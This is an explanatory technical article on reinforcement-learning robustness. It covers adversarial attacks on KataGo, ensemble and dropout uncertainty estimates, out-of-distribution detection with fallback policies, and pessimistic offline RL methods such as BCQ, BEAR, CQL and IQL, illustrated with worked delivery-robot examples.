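The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But defensive training also weakened the network from the nine rounds, which lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, which limits how many rounds a developer can run.

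Tseng and colleagues report that another network, ResTNet, which combines convolutions with a transformer, handled loop positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's exploitability among the flaws of Go programs. It cites the earlier attacks but doesn't run new ones, so it isn't evidence of how well recent versions of KataGo resist such attacks.

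### Unfamiliar positions or a wrong rule?

Large loops are out-of-distribution in that they are rare in the training games. But Wu suspects the fault is more specific, and that the network may have learned a way of counting liberties that works for almost every group but fails for loops.

In a convolutional network, information travels from one point to its neighbours at each layer. A simple way to count liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total to the other. In a chain of three stones with 1, 0 and 2 liberties, the middle stone receives 1 from one side and 2 from the other, which gives the correct total of 3. In a loop, the count keeps circulating and adds the same liberties again on each lap. If the loop has 3 liberties, the count is 3 after one lap, 6 after two and 9 after three, so a group close to capture looks safe. To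 avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it has already counted. Training is unlikely to produce that more complicated rule if the simple one is right in over 99.9% of games.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea. His best evidence comes from edited positions, where the error consistently disappears if the surrounding group no longer links back to itself, even if the inner group is still enclosed. Wang and colleagues made similar edits. In one real position, changing the colour of a single stone left the best moves and the safety of every group unchanged, but completely changed the evaluations from many versions of KataGo. Rarity alone doesn't easily explain such a sharp change between two nearly identical boards.

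In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says he had found the same trouble with loops in two other Go programs, ELF and Leela Zero, a couple of years earlier. This suggests that the errors are not random guesses about unfamiliar boards, since independently trained networks that were guessing should disagree more often about whether a loop is safe.

The transformer failed too, even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so convolutions can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would succeed. The transformer could also have learned its own faulty counting rule.

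The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage of loops would let a faulty rule survive training. To tell them apart, researchers could test positions that are equally rare but contain no loop. If rarity alone causes the errors, the network should misjudge these positions about as badly. If the network double-counts liberties, its errors should occur mainly on loops, and it should overestimate the looped group's safety. Researchers could also look for the liberty count inside the network and change it directly. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in layer 26 that respond strongly to whether the loop is closed, and training on loops changes the same channels. This shows where the error has an effect, but not that those channels count liberties.

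Attempts to repair the network by training it on some loops didn't teach it a rule that covers all of them. New adversaries still succeeded by changing the loop's size, its location or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human.

### Average skill and the worst case

This kind of weakness can have almost no effect on an average win rate. If unsafe loops occurred in 0.1% of ordinary games and KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an opponent that creates a loop in every game can exploit the same weakness to win 97% of the time.

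*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a huge number of errors that new adversaries will keep finding. The evidence so far supports something in between. Most of the reliable attacks use loops, so they may share a cause, but no repair has removed it. The passing and gift attacks exploit separate faults.

We can conclude less about systems with no opponent, because nothing in their surroundings searches for their mistakes. For example, no one places staircases where the delivery robot's critic is most wrong. The adversary was trained for more than 2,000 GPU-days to find a mistake in KataGo's play, so its win rates don't measure how often KataGo would make that mistake by chance.

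A system can also seek out inputs that its own network overrates, as an actor does when it trains against a critic. KataGo's tree search likewise favours moves that lead to overrated positions, and KataGo placed every stone of those loops itself. The experiments don't separate the effect of its search from that of the adversary's moves, so they can't show how often an agent would reach such positions without an adversary.

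## Can a value network signal that it does not know?

KataGo's value head confidently predicted wins in games that KataGo was about to lose. To get a warning in such cases, designers need a second number that rises when the network has little training data similar to the input. They usually use the disagreement between several estimates of the same action's value, but some ways of producing those estimates work much better than others.

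### Five critics and two actions

Suppose that five critics trained on the same log rate two actions as follows:

| Action | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
| Unfamiliar | 14, 9, 12, 16, 9 | 12.0 | 2.76 | 9.24 |

An agent that used only the mean would take the unfamiliar action. Subtracting one standard deviation narrowly reverses the choice. With three quarters of a standard deviation, the unfamiliar action would still win by 9.93 to 9.89. The reduced value is called a "lower confidence bound", although the true value may lie below it. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) recommend subtracting four or eight standard deviations, or even more, as a starting point. If the spread measured the critics' errors correctly and the errors were Gaussian,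 the true value would be four or more standard deviations below the mean only about 3 times in 100,000.

Now suppose that all five critics continue the same upward trend beyond the data and rate the unfamiliar action at 14.1, 13.9, 14.0, 14.2 and 13.8. The standard deviation is again 0.14, the lower bound is 13.86, and the agent takes the unfamiliar action. A larger weight doesn't help, because both actions now have the same spread.

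### Ways to make the estimates differ

The most direct way to get this signal is to train separate networks from different random starting weights, but each added network requires more computation. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version that needs less computation, in which one network has several output layers, called heads, that each estimate Q. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes each head as having its own random starting weights, learning from its own random share of the data, and computing its targets from an older copy of itself. The aim was to improve exploration, so the agent picks one head at random and follows it for a whole episode. The size of each head's share of the data made little difference to performance.

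Different starting weights may not be enough. If an agent has never received a reward, every head may learn to predict 0 for all states, including those it has never visited. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out this problem and propose adding a fixed random network, the prior, to each critic:

Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)

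Training changes f_k but not the prior p_k. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10. The first critic's prior gives 3 for this action and −2 for an unfamiliar one. Its trainable part has to learn 7 for the familiar action, and if it predicts 7 for the unfamiliar one too, the total there is 5. The second critic's priors are −1 and 4, so its trainable part has to learn 11, and if it also predicts 11 for the unfamiliar action, the total there is 15. The critics therefore agree on the familiar action, for which they have data, but differ by 10 on the unfamiliar one.

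For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and designers have to choose the size of the priors, which affects how much the critics disagree. Priors also don't remove a trend that all the critics share. If the trainable parts all rise towards 14, the priors only scatter the estimates around 14. In the five-critic example, subtracting one standard deviation would make the familiar action look better only if the standard deviation exceeded 4.1.

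Dropout needs only one network. It randomly switches off units during training. If this continues when the agent uses the network, repeated passes on the same input give different estimates, and their spread serves as a measure of uncertainty.

But more data don't necessarily reduce this spread. Suppose an estimate of 10 is the sum of 100 units, each of which is on half the time and contributes 0.2 when on. The standard deviation is 0.2 × √(100 × 0.25) = 1, whether the training data contain ten trials of the action or ten million. Osband and colleagues prove that the dropout spread is the same after training on many copies of a dataset as after training on one. A later version, concrete dropout, learns how often to switch units off, but Osband and colleagues note that it has no guarantee of how quickly the estimate improves.

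### The spread of returns is something else

A distributional critic predicts the possible returns from an action and how likely each one is. The predicted distribution describes how random the return is, but it doesn't measure how reliable the prediction is.

Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0, a well-trained distributional critic assigns each result a probability of one half. The standard deviation of the return is 0.5, even after a million flips. The uncertainty about the average return, by contrast, is about 0.5/√n after n flips, so it falls from 0.25 after four flips to 0.005 after 10,000.

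The predicted range can therefore be wide even when data are plentiful. It can also be narrow for an untried action, because the range itself is then an extrapolation. For example, the network might predict a return between 13.9 and 14.1 for an untried action that would break the robot's arm.

Distributional critics are still useful for familiar actions. Suppose one route always returns 10, and another returns 12 nine times in ten and −8 otherwise. Both average 10, and only a distributional critic can distinguish them. Designers can also train several distributional critics and compare their predictions. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, ensemble quantile networks. Each network predicts the spread of returns, and the disagreement between networks with random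 priors measures the lack of data.

### Why some ensembles need hundreds of critics

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how well an ensemble works without other safeguards. They increased the number of critics from two to N and used the lowest of the N estimates for both the targets and the actor. On data from a half-trained one-legged robot, the score was 0.8 with two critics and 100.3 with 500, where 100 is expert level. Throughout a run on a two-legged robot, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, so their disagreement contained information about unfamiliarity.

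As with twin critics, taking the lowest of N critics' estimates subtracts a margin for uncertainty from their mean. If the estimates are Gaussian, the margin averages 0.56 standard deviations for two critics, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. It grows roughly as √(2 log N), as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, so going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles it.

An and colleagues explain the need for so many critics by the similarity of their slopes. Training makes the critics agree at a recorded action. If they continue from there in straight lines, their disagreement about a nearby unrecorded action depends on how much their slopes differ. Suppose the slopes average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. At a distance k from the recorded action, the mean estimate has risen by 2k and the standard deviation is 0.8k. If the agent subtracts c standard deviations, its cautious estimate changes by

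k(2 − 0.8c)

This is negative only if c exceeds 2.5, which takes about 100 critics. If the standard deviation of the slopes were 2, four critics would be enough. If it were 0.1, c would have to exceed 20, and no practical number of critics would be enough. The problem is harder with many joints, because the critics' slopes may differ in most directions of movement but be nearly the same in one. The actor can then move the arm in that direction with little penalty.

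An and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the critics' slopes apart at recorded actions. On the one-legged robot's tasks, this reduced the number of critics from 200–500 to fewer than 50. On only 5,000 steps of human demonstrations with a robot hand, it raised the score from 9.5 to 52.1. But the term itself causes part of the critics' disagreement, so the size of that disagreement also depends on how strongly the designer weights the term.

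Later work has reduced the number of critics. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022), for example, does so by using more examples in each update. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the original method as often needing a large ensemble for stable results. However, *UNIQ* points out that ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method with just two critics, can match or beat the diversified ensemble. High scores on these tasks therefore don't prove that an ensemble measures its uncertainty well.

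### Passing uncertainty back to earlier states

If a critic's value estimate for the next state is uncertain, its estimate for the action that leads there should also be uncertain, but bootstrapping can remove this uncertainty.

Suppose an action leads to a state whose value could be anywhere from 8 to 12, with no reward on the way. A network that learns a mean and a spread by minimizing the squared error between prediction and target, treating the two as independent, will learn a mean of 10 and a spread of zero. Osband and colleagues show that this happens even if the uncertainty about the later state is exactly right. Bootstrapped heads avoid the problem because each learns from its own target. If five heads estimate the next state's value as 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, they learn five different values for the action.

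Many ensemble methods lose this advantage by giving all critics the same cautious target. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this can even make the final estimate too optimistic. A simple critic, Q = w × force, shows how. Suppose that every force is truly worth 0, and that the log contains only a force of 0.5. The critics' targets for it average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. (We can ignore discounting here.)

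- **Independent targets.** Each critic fits its own target, so the estimates for 0.5 average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates for −0.5 are their mirror image, with the same mean and spread. Subtracting one standard deviation gives −1, which is cautious.
- **Shared targets.** Every critic receives the target 0 − 1 = −1 and learns w = −2. All of them then return +1 for a force of −0.5. They agree perfectly, so the agent subtracts nothing and overestimates an action it has never tried.

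Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the effect mathematically for infinitely wide networks, then ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems with linear critics. In 221 of those runs, shared targets raised the estimate of at least one state-action pair when they should have lowered it. This can't happen with independent targets, because the agent subtracts the spread only after training.

The experiments confirmed that the choice between independent and shared targets matters. In two very large mazes with a four-legged robot, agents trained with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. Agents trained with shared targets failed completely in the maze tasks with either number of critics, although the two programs differed by only two lines of code.

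This is harder to reconcile with the results on walking and running robots. An and colleagues got very good results there with shared targets, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found that in 7 of 12 settings, a shared minimum over 64 critics did much worse than a shared minimum over 4. An and colleagues chose the number of critics separately for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

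Independent targets keep the agent's estimate below the average of its critics, but that average can be far too high. If all five critics return about 14 for an action worth −5, independent training doesn't correct the error. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when the data came only from experts, ensembles needed an extra penalty on unrecorded actions, because the critics had no examples of worse actions to learn from.

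Ensembles that take less compute also did badly in the mazes. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried multiple heads on a shared network and two other methods that share most of the weights, and all three failed with most settings. Training 64 separate networks was reliable but by far the slowest method, running at 11% of the speed of training a single network, compared with 88% for 64 heads.

### Can the spread identify unfamiliar states?

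High scores in a maze are indirect evidence that a Q-network is more uncertain in unfamiliar situations. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested this directly in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained agents on one version of each of two tasks, then changed the task in several steps. In the first task, an agent walked between two rooms, and the researchers gradually moved its starting point and goal to positions not used in training. The second task was Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a rocket, and they moved the landing pad further and further away.

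The experiment compared ten bootstrapped heads, the same heads with a random prior, and concrete dropout. Each method raised an alarm if its uncertainty exceeded the training average by more than one standard deviation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar samples that raise an alarm. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Two rooms | Lunar Lander |
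|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped heads, with or without a prior | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrapped heads were better at detecting larger changes, and their uncertainty rose as the agent's returns fell. Dropout showed neither pattern. In one comparison, its uncertainty dropped sharply between two versions of the task even though the agent did worse on the second.

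The lowest score for the heads, 0.674, is less informative than it looks. It is only slightly above the 0.667 that a detector would score by labelling every sample unfamiliar, if there were equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar samples. But the smallest change moved the starting points and goals by only one square, so 64% of the "unfamiliar" episodes began with a combination that could also have occurred in training. A detector that correctly treated these as familiar would have lost points.

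*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the newest benchmark, also finds that how well detectors work depends on what has changed. It tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance, using a DQN agent that plays Lunar Lander. Several detectors recognized corrupted observations and sudden switches in conditions well, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were hard to detect.

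Critics are particularly poor at detecting when an action's effects have changed, because their only inputs are the state and the action. If the delivery robot's brakes wear out, the corridor looks the same and all its critics still give braking late its old value. Their estimates may diverge only once the robot has reached an unfamiliar state, such as the edge of the stairs. A model that predicts the next state can reveal the fault earlier, when the robot fails to slow down as predicted.

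Even a detector that looks only for unfamiliar actions can be less reliable when those actions differ only slightly from familiar ones. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct actions and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. The method detected actions with a lot of added noise almost perfectly, but was less reliable with a little noise. Neither test shows how well it would detect the actions an actor finds by searching for high value estimates.

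### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) examines whether detecting unfamiliar situations could prevent accidents. A simulated robot arm had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target, and succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. The researchers then made five changes and recorded 100 runs with each. They counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

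Three detectors monitored the arm, none of which used a critic. One measured the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state, one predicted the next few states from the sequence so far, and one predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three did well on the usual measure, AUROC, with averages of 0.89 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random step from a changed environment than to a random step from the original one.

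But an alarm has to come early enough to prevent the accident. To measure how early, the researchers reran each accident run from the same starting conditions, stopping the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the accident no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. The last two columns of the table are for the detector with the best average rate of timely alarms, which predicted the next state from the current state and action.

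| Change | Accidents in 100 runs | Preventable by stopping | Accidents with a timely alarm | Runs without an accident that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

For the moving box, this detector had an AUROC of 0.98, but it gave a timely alarm for only 29% of accidents. On average across the five changes, the three detectors gave timely alarms for 52% to 65% of accidents and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of runs without an accident.

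Most of these false alarms came from boxes that really were different but that the arm could often handle. With the heavy box, for example, the arm still succeeded in 82 of 100 runs. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity can't distinguish the unfamiliar cases the arm can handle from those it can't.

False alarms also occur in familiar surroundings. Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of familiar steps would exceed it. If the steps were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 50-step episode would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A higher threshold would make false alarms less likely but would also delay or prevent some correct ones.

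Eilers and colleagues describe another source of false alarms, which affects ensembles that compare recommended actions. Suppose the delivery robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side. Five of its ten networks recommend left and five recommend right, so the ensemble seems uncertain even though all ten were trained well on this kind of situation. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. Comparing the networks' Q-values for the same action would also help here, since well-trained networks should all give each side a value of about 10.

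### Slow changes

A threshold on each step's error can miss a small but permanent change. For example, if a worn wheel raises a robot's prediction error by 0.3 at every step, an alarm set to sound when the error is 1.0 above its usual average will never sound, however far the robot drifts off course.

The cumulative sum method, one of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues tested, adds up small deviations:

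g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the current error, ν is its usual average and k is a small allowance for normal variation. With k = 0.1, the worn wheel adds 0.2 to the total at each step, so the total passes a limit of 2 on the eleventh step. The method has the opposite weakness with brief faults. A single error of 1.5 above average raises the total to only 1.4, and it then shrinks by 0.1 per step if the later errors are normal. The simple threshold would have caught that fault at once.

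Designers could run both detectors together and accept more false alarms. But a delay of eleven steps may already be too long, since stopping that much later in the robot-arm tests would often have been too late to save the box.

### What happens after the alarm

Haider and colleagues call detection useless without a fallback that keeps the system in a safe state. In their test with the moving box, stopping could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents, so even with a perfect detector, 41 would have remained. The arm needed a better response, such as putting the box down.

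Eilers and colleagues describe a common rule for critics. The agent takes the action with the highest average Q-value if the critics' variance is below a threshold, and otherwise hands control to a backup policy. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest handing control to a human supervisor instead, which works only if the supervisor has enough time to understand the situation and act.

The response can also be gradual. Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, combine a critic with a planner that controls a simulated car's speed near pedestrians. They run the critic ten times with dropout and convert the spread into a confidence φ between 0 and 1. The planner's lower bound on the value of a situation is then

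(1 − φ) × cautious estimate + φ × critic's estimate

where the cautious estimate comes from a hand-written rule about possible collisions. If that rule gives −10 and the critic gives 8, the lower bound is 6.2 at a confidence of 0.9 and −6.4 at a confidence of 0.2. The planner stops examining a line of play when its lower bound is close to its upper bound, for which it uses the critic's estimate. Low confidence therefore makes it look further ahead, while high confidence saves time.

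Pfaffmann and colleagues report that the car may drive more safely than with the methods they compared, and that it plans much faster than with other planners of this kind. They also correct the confidence values using separate traffic scenes, but these come from the same simulator as the training scenes, so the correction doesn't ensure that confidence falls in unfamiliar traffic. If confidence stays high there, the planner will look less far ahead even though the critic is unreliable.

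A fallback also has to be safe from wherever the system is when the alarm sounds. For the delivery robot near the stairs, a warning at 3 metres is early enough, but one at 1 metre is too late. Stopping is harmless in an empty corridor but may cause a crash in fast traffic. If the fallback is another learned policy, it may be no better prepared for the unfamiliar situation that set off the alarm.

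## How much does deliberate pessimism help, and what does it cost?

Many offline methods penalize unfamiliar actions during training instead of flagging them, so the finished policy rarely chooses them. This deliberate pessimism doesn't require measuring how uncertain each estimate is.

Of the four usual reference methods, BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions the agent may choose. CQL lowers the value estimates for actions missing from the data, and IQL never evaluates such actions during training.

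### Five routes from one junction

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 100 trips from the same junction. Each trip ends with the delivery, so a route's value is its average return and no bootstrapping is needed. The critic's estimates match the logged averages for the three recorded routes and are extrapolated for the other two.

| Route | Trips in the log | Critic's estimate | True value |
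|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 70 | 4 | 4 |
| Side corridor | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Loading bay | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Stairs | 0 | 12 | −5 |
| Lift | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The loading bay looks good only because both recorded trips were lucky. Ordinary Q-learning picks the stairs, which have the highest estimate. The lift is the best route, but nobody has tried it.

### Restricting the choice of actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to remedy extrapolation error. The tabular version changes only the maximum in the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), restricting it to actions that the log contains for s′. In Murphy's corridor, the false value of 3 for going up from s3 would then never enter a target.

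Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the log doesn't break off mid-episode. At the junction, the results of a trip depend partly on luck, so the guarantee doesn't apply. BCQ avoids the stairs but picks the loading bay.

With continuous actions, hardly any action appears in the log twice, so BCQ needs a looser definition of "recorded". It works in three steps:

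1. A generative model, trained to imitate the log, proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most Φ to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimate.

BCQ's targets are a weighted average of two critics' estimates, with more weight on the lower one. With one sampled action (n = 1) and no perturbation (Φ = 0), BCQ only imitates the logged data. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

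At the junction, we can ignore the adjustment and draw ten proposals in proportion to how often each route appears in the log. The chance that none of them is the loading bay is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The robot takes the side corridor 79% of the time, the loading bay 18% and the main corridor 3%. With a single proposal, it would take the main corridor 70% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues (2019) argue that BCQ stays too close to the recorded behaviour. If the recorded actions were random, a policy that resembles them will also act almost randomly. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), only requires the policy to stay within the data's support, meaning the actions that the behaviour policy takes with at least some minimum probability. The new policy can choose any of these actions with any frequency.

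With a minimum of 5%, the junction's support contains only the two corridors, so BEAR always takes the side corridor and gets a return of 6. A policy that had to match the log's proportions would average 0.7 × 4 + 0.28 × 6 + 0.02 × 2 = 4.52.

In practice, the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, so BEAR compares samples of actions. It trains the actor to

maximize E[min Q_j(s,a)] subject to MMD(recorded actions, actor's actions) ≤ 0.05

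where the minimum covers several critics. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is small when actions from the two sources are about as similar to each other as actions from the same source are. With only four or five samples from each, it responds mainly to whether the actions fall in the same range, and much less to how often each occurs.

Kumar and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit has two terms that trade off against each other. Allowing more actions increases the possible damage from wrong estimates, but allowing fewer makes excluding the best action more likely. At the junction, excluding the lift means a loss of 8 − 6 = 2.

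### Lowering the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the agent free to choose any action but makes unrecorded ones look worse. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. For each recorded step, the loss is

α [log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)] + ½ (Q(s,a) − target)²

where a is the recorded action, the sum covers all possible actions a′, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. The log-sum term is close to the highest estimate in the state. For estimates of 12 and 7, for example, it is 12.007. Reducing it therefore pushes down whichever actions look best, while the next term pushes the recorded action up.

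For a table, setting the derivative to zero shows where a recorded action's estimate settles:

Q(a) = target − α (p_Q(a)/p_log(a) − 1)

Here p_log(a) is the action's share of the log, and p_Q(a) is its probability under a softmax over the estimates. The penalty lowers the action's estimate when p_Q(a) is greater than p_log(a) and raises it when p_Q(a) is smaller.

With α = 1, the estimates settle at 4.53 for the main corridor, 5.05 for the side corridor and 3.60 for the loading bay. The loading bay falls furthest of the three because its softmax probability of 12.8% is 6.4 times its 2% share of the log, which makes its estimate 9 − (6.4 − 1) = 3.6. The stairs and the lift have no target to counteract the penalty, so their estimates keep falling for as long as training continues. CQL therefore picks the side corridor, which has the highest estimate.

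CQL's lower bound applies to the average over the actions that the policy chooses, not to each estimate individually. In this example, the estimate for the main corridor is 4.53, which is above the true value of 4. But for a policy that follows the softmax probabilities, the average estimate is 4.70, which is below the true average of 4.84.

Kumar and colleagues prove the bound for states in the dataset if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error and the policy changes slowly. For simplicity, they assume that the data give every action some probability in each recorded state. The proofs cover tables, linear critics and some idealised networks, but not deep networks in general.

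Another test of the bound used a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives each method's average predicted value minus the return its policy actually earned, so a positive number is an overestimate.

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL without the term that raises recorded actions | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixture of policies | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
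| Half-trained policy | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL produced estimates below the true values on all three datasets. Raising the estimates for recorded actions made CQL much less pessimistic, and in these tests its estimates still stayed below the true values.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates the critic on untried actions during training. It uses a statistic called an expectile to estimate how good the better recorded actions are. Using the next recorded action in each target would also avoid untried actions, but it would give the value of the recorded behaviour, including its mistakes.

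For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a set of values is the number V that minimizes the average of

τ (Q − V)² where Q is above V, and (1 − τ)(Q − V)² where Q is below V

With τ = 0.5, this is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value. At the junction with τ = 0.7, the pulls from above and below balance when

0.7 × [0.28 (6 − V) + 0.02 (9 − V)] = 0.3 × 0.7 (V − 4)

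which gives V = 5.1. The plain average is 4.66, and τ = 0.99 would give 7.53.

IQL alternates between fitting V(s) to the expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions and fitting Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) with the ordinary squared error. Separating the two updates keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the value estimates. If an action returns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, the 0.9-expectile of its returns is 9, although its expected return is only 5. The squared-error update averages over these random outcomes before the expectile is taken, as long as the log contains enough trials.

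The policy then learns to imitate the logged actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)). A larger β favours actions with high estimates more strongly. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 for a robot hand and a kitchen robot. With those settings, our robot takes the side corridor 45% of the time, the main corridor 41% and the loading bay 14%.

| Method | Route chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
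| Ordinary Q-learning | Stairs | −5 |
| BCQ with a table | Loading bay | 2 |
| BCQ with ten proposals | Side corridor (79%) | 6 |
| BEAR, minimum 5% | Side corridor | 6 |
| CQL, α = 1 | Side corridor | 6 |
| IQL, τ = 0.7, β = 0.5 | Side corridor (45%) | 6 |

### How much it helps

In the experiments where ordinary actor-critic training failed offline, BCQ had stable value estimates and matched or beat the policy that produced the data. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained BCQ on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than the expert. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on clean expert data.

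On data from half-trained policies, Kumar and colleagues found that BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which often did about as well as plain imitation. BCQ also did poorly on random data, where BEAR learned well.

Later comparisons mostly use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The CQL paper tests methods on datasets that combine random and expert behaviour, as real logs might. On one of these, for a two-legged walker, CQL scored 91.1, BEAR 1.9 and plain imitation 0.7. The BEAR paper had already warned that restricting actions can be too conservative when the data come from several policies.

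Kostrikov and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets of walking and running robots and six mazes for a four-legged robot. These are the average scores:

| Method | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all episodes | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Copying the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

On the walking and running tasks, copying the best tenth of the episodes did nearly as well as CQL or IQL. Those datasets contain many good episodes, so there is little to gain from estimating values. In the larger mazes, few or no recorded episodes go all the way from start to goal, so the agent has to join parts of different episodes. That requires passing value estimates back from later steps to earlier ones, and the pessimistic critics did far better than copying. Still, in the two largest mazes, IQL scored only 39.6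 and 47.5, and CQL scored about 15 in each.

### Good actions that nobody tried

None of the four methods takes the lift at the junction. They treat the lift and the stairs alike because nothing in the log distinguishes the two.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, show the same drawback in a trained critic. They collected a million steps from a skilled policy that balances a double pendulum, then examined the two most common states. In both, the data lacked the action with the highest true value, though that action lay between recorded actions or close to them. The critic of TD3+BC, a method that keeps the policy near the recorded actions, misjudged the values in that region.

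Their method, SQOG, lets the critic generalize to such actions. It takes a recorded action, adds random noise, and trains the critic to give the noisy action about the same value as the original:

(Q(s, a + noise) − Q(s,a))²

where Q(s,a) counts as a fixed target. Yao and colleagues justify this for the convex hull of the data and a surrounding neighbourhood. They leave actions further away as an open problem.

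SQOG averaged 70.7 on 12 walking and running datasets. MCQ, another method designed to be less pessimistic, averaged 68.4, CQL 61.8 and IQL 59.9. These averages are lower than those in the table above partly because they include three datasets of random behaviour. On four simpler mazes, SQOG averaged 124.7, against 19.6 for CQL and 37.2 for IQL. So allowing some generalization can improve scores, at least in simulators where a wrong guess does no damage.

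Yao and colleagues describe the region around the data as having "safety guarantees". These guarantees limit how much the critic's estimates can change between nearby actions, but the true values have no such limit. Suppose the log shows the robot passing a pillar by steering 0.3 to the left or 0.3 to the right. Driving straight ahead is halfway between these actions and hits the pillar, but SQOG would train the critic to value it like a successful pass.

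The neighbourhood can also be large, since it may extend beyond the hull by the hull's diameter in each direction. If recorded forces run from −0.2 to 0.4, the neighbourhood could run from −0.8 to 1.0, which covers nearly every force the robot can apply.

IQL has a related weakness, even though it never evaluates untried actions in training. Kostrikov and colleagues use a policy that outputs a bell curve over actions, which can't represent "left or right but not straight ahead". If the policy imitates both ways round the pillar equally, the centre of its curve points at the pillar.

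### Settings that the log can't choose

The results at the junction also depend on each method's settings. Lowering BEAR's minimum probability from 5% to 1% brings the loading bay into the support, and BEAR then picks it. CQL picks the loading bay with α = 0.1, the side corridor with α = 1 and the main corridor with α = 5. Raising IQL's β from 0.5 to 1 makes the loading bay its most frequent choice, at 52%.

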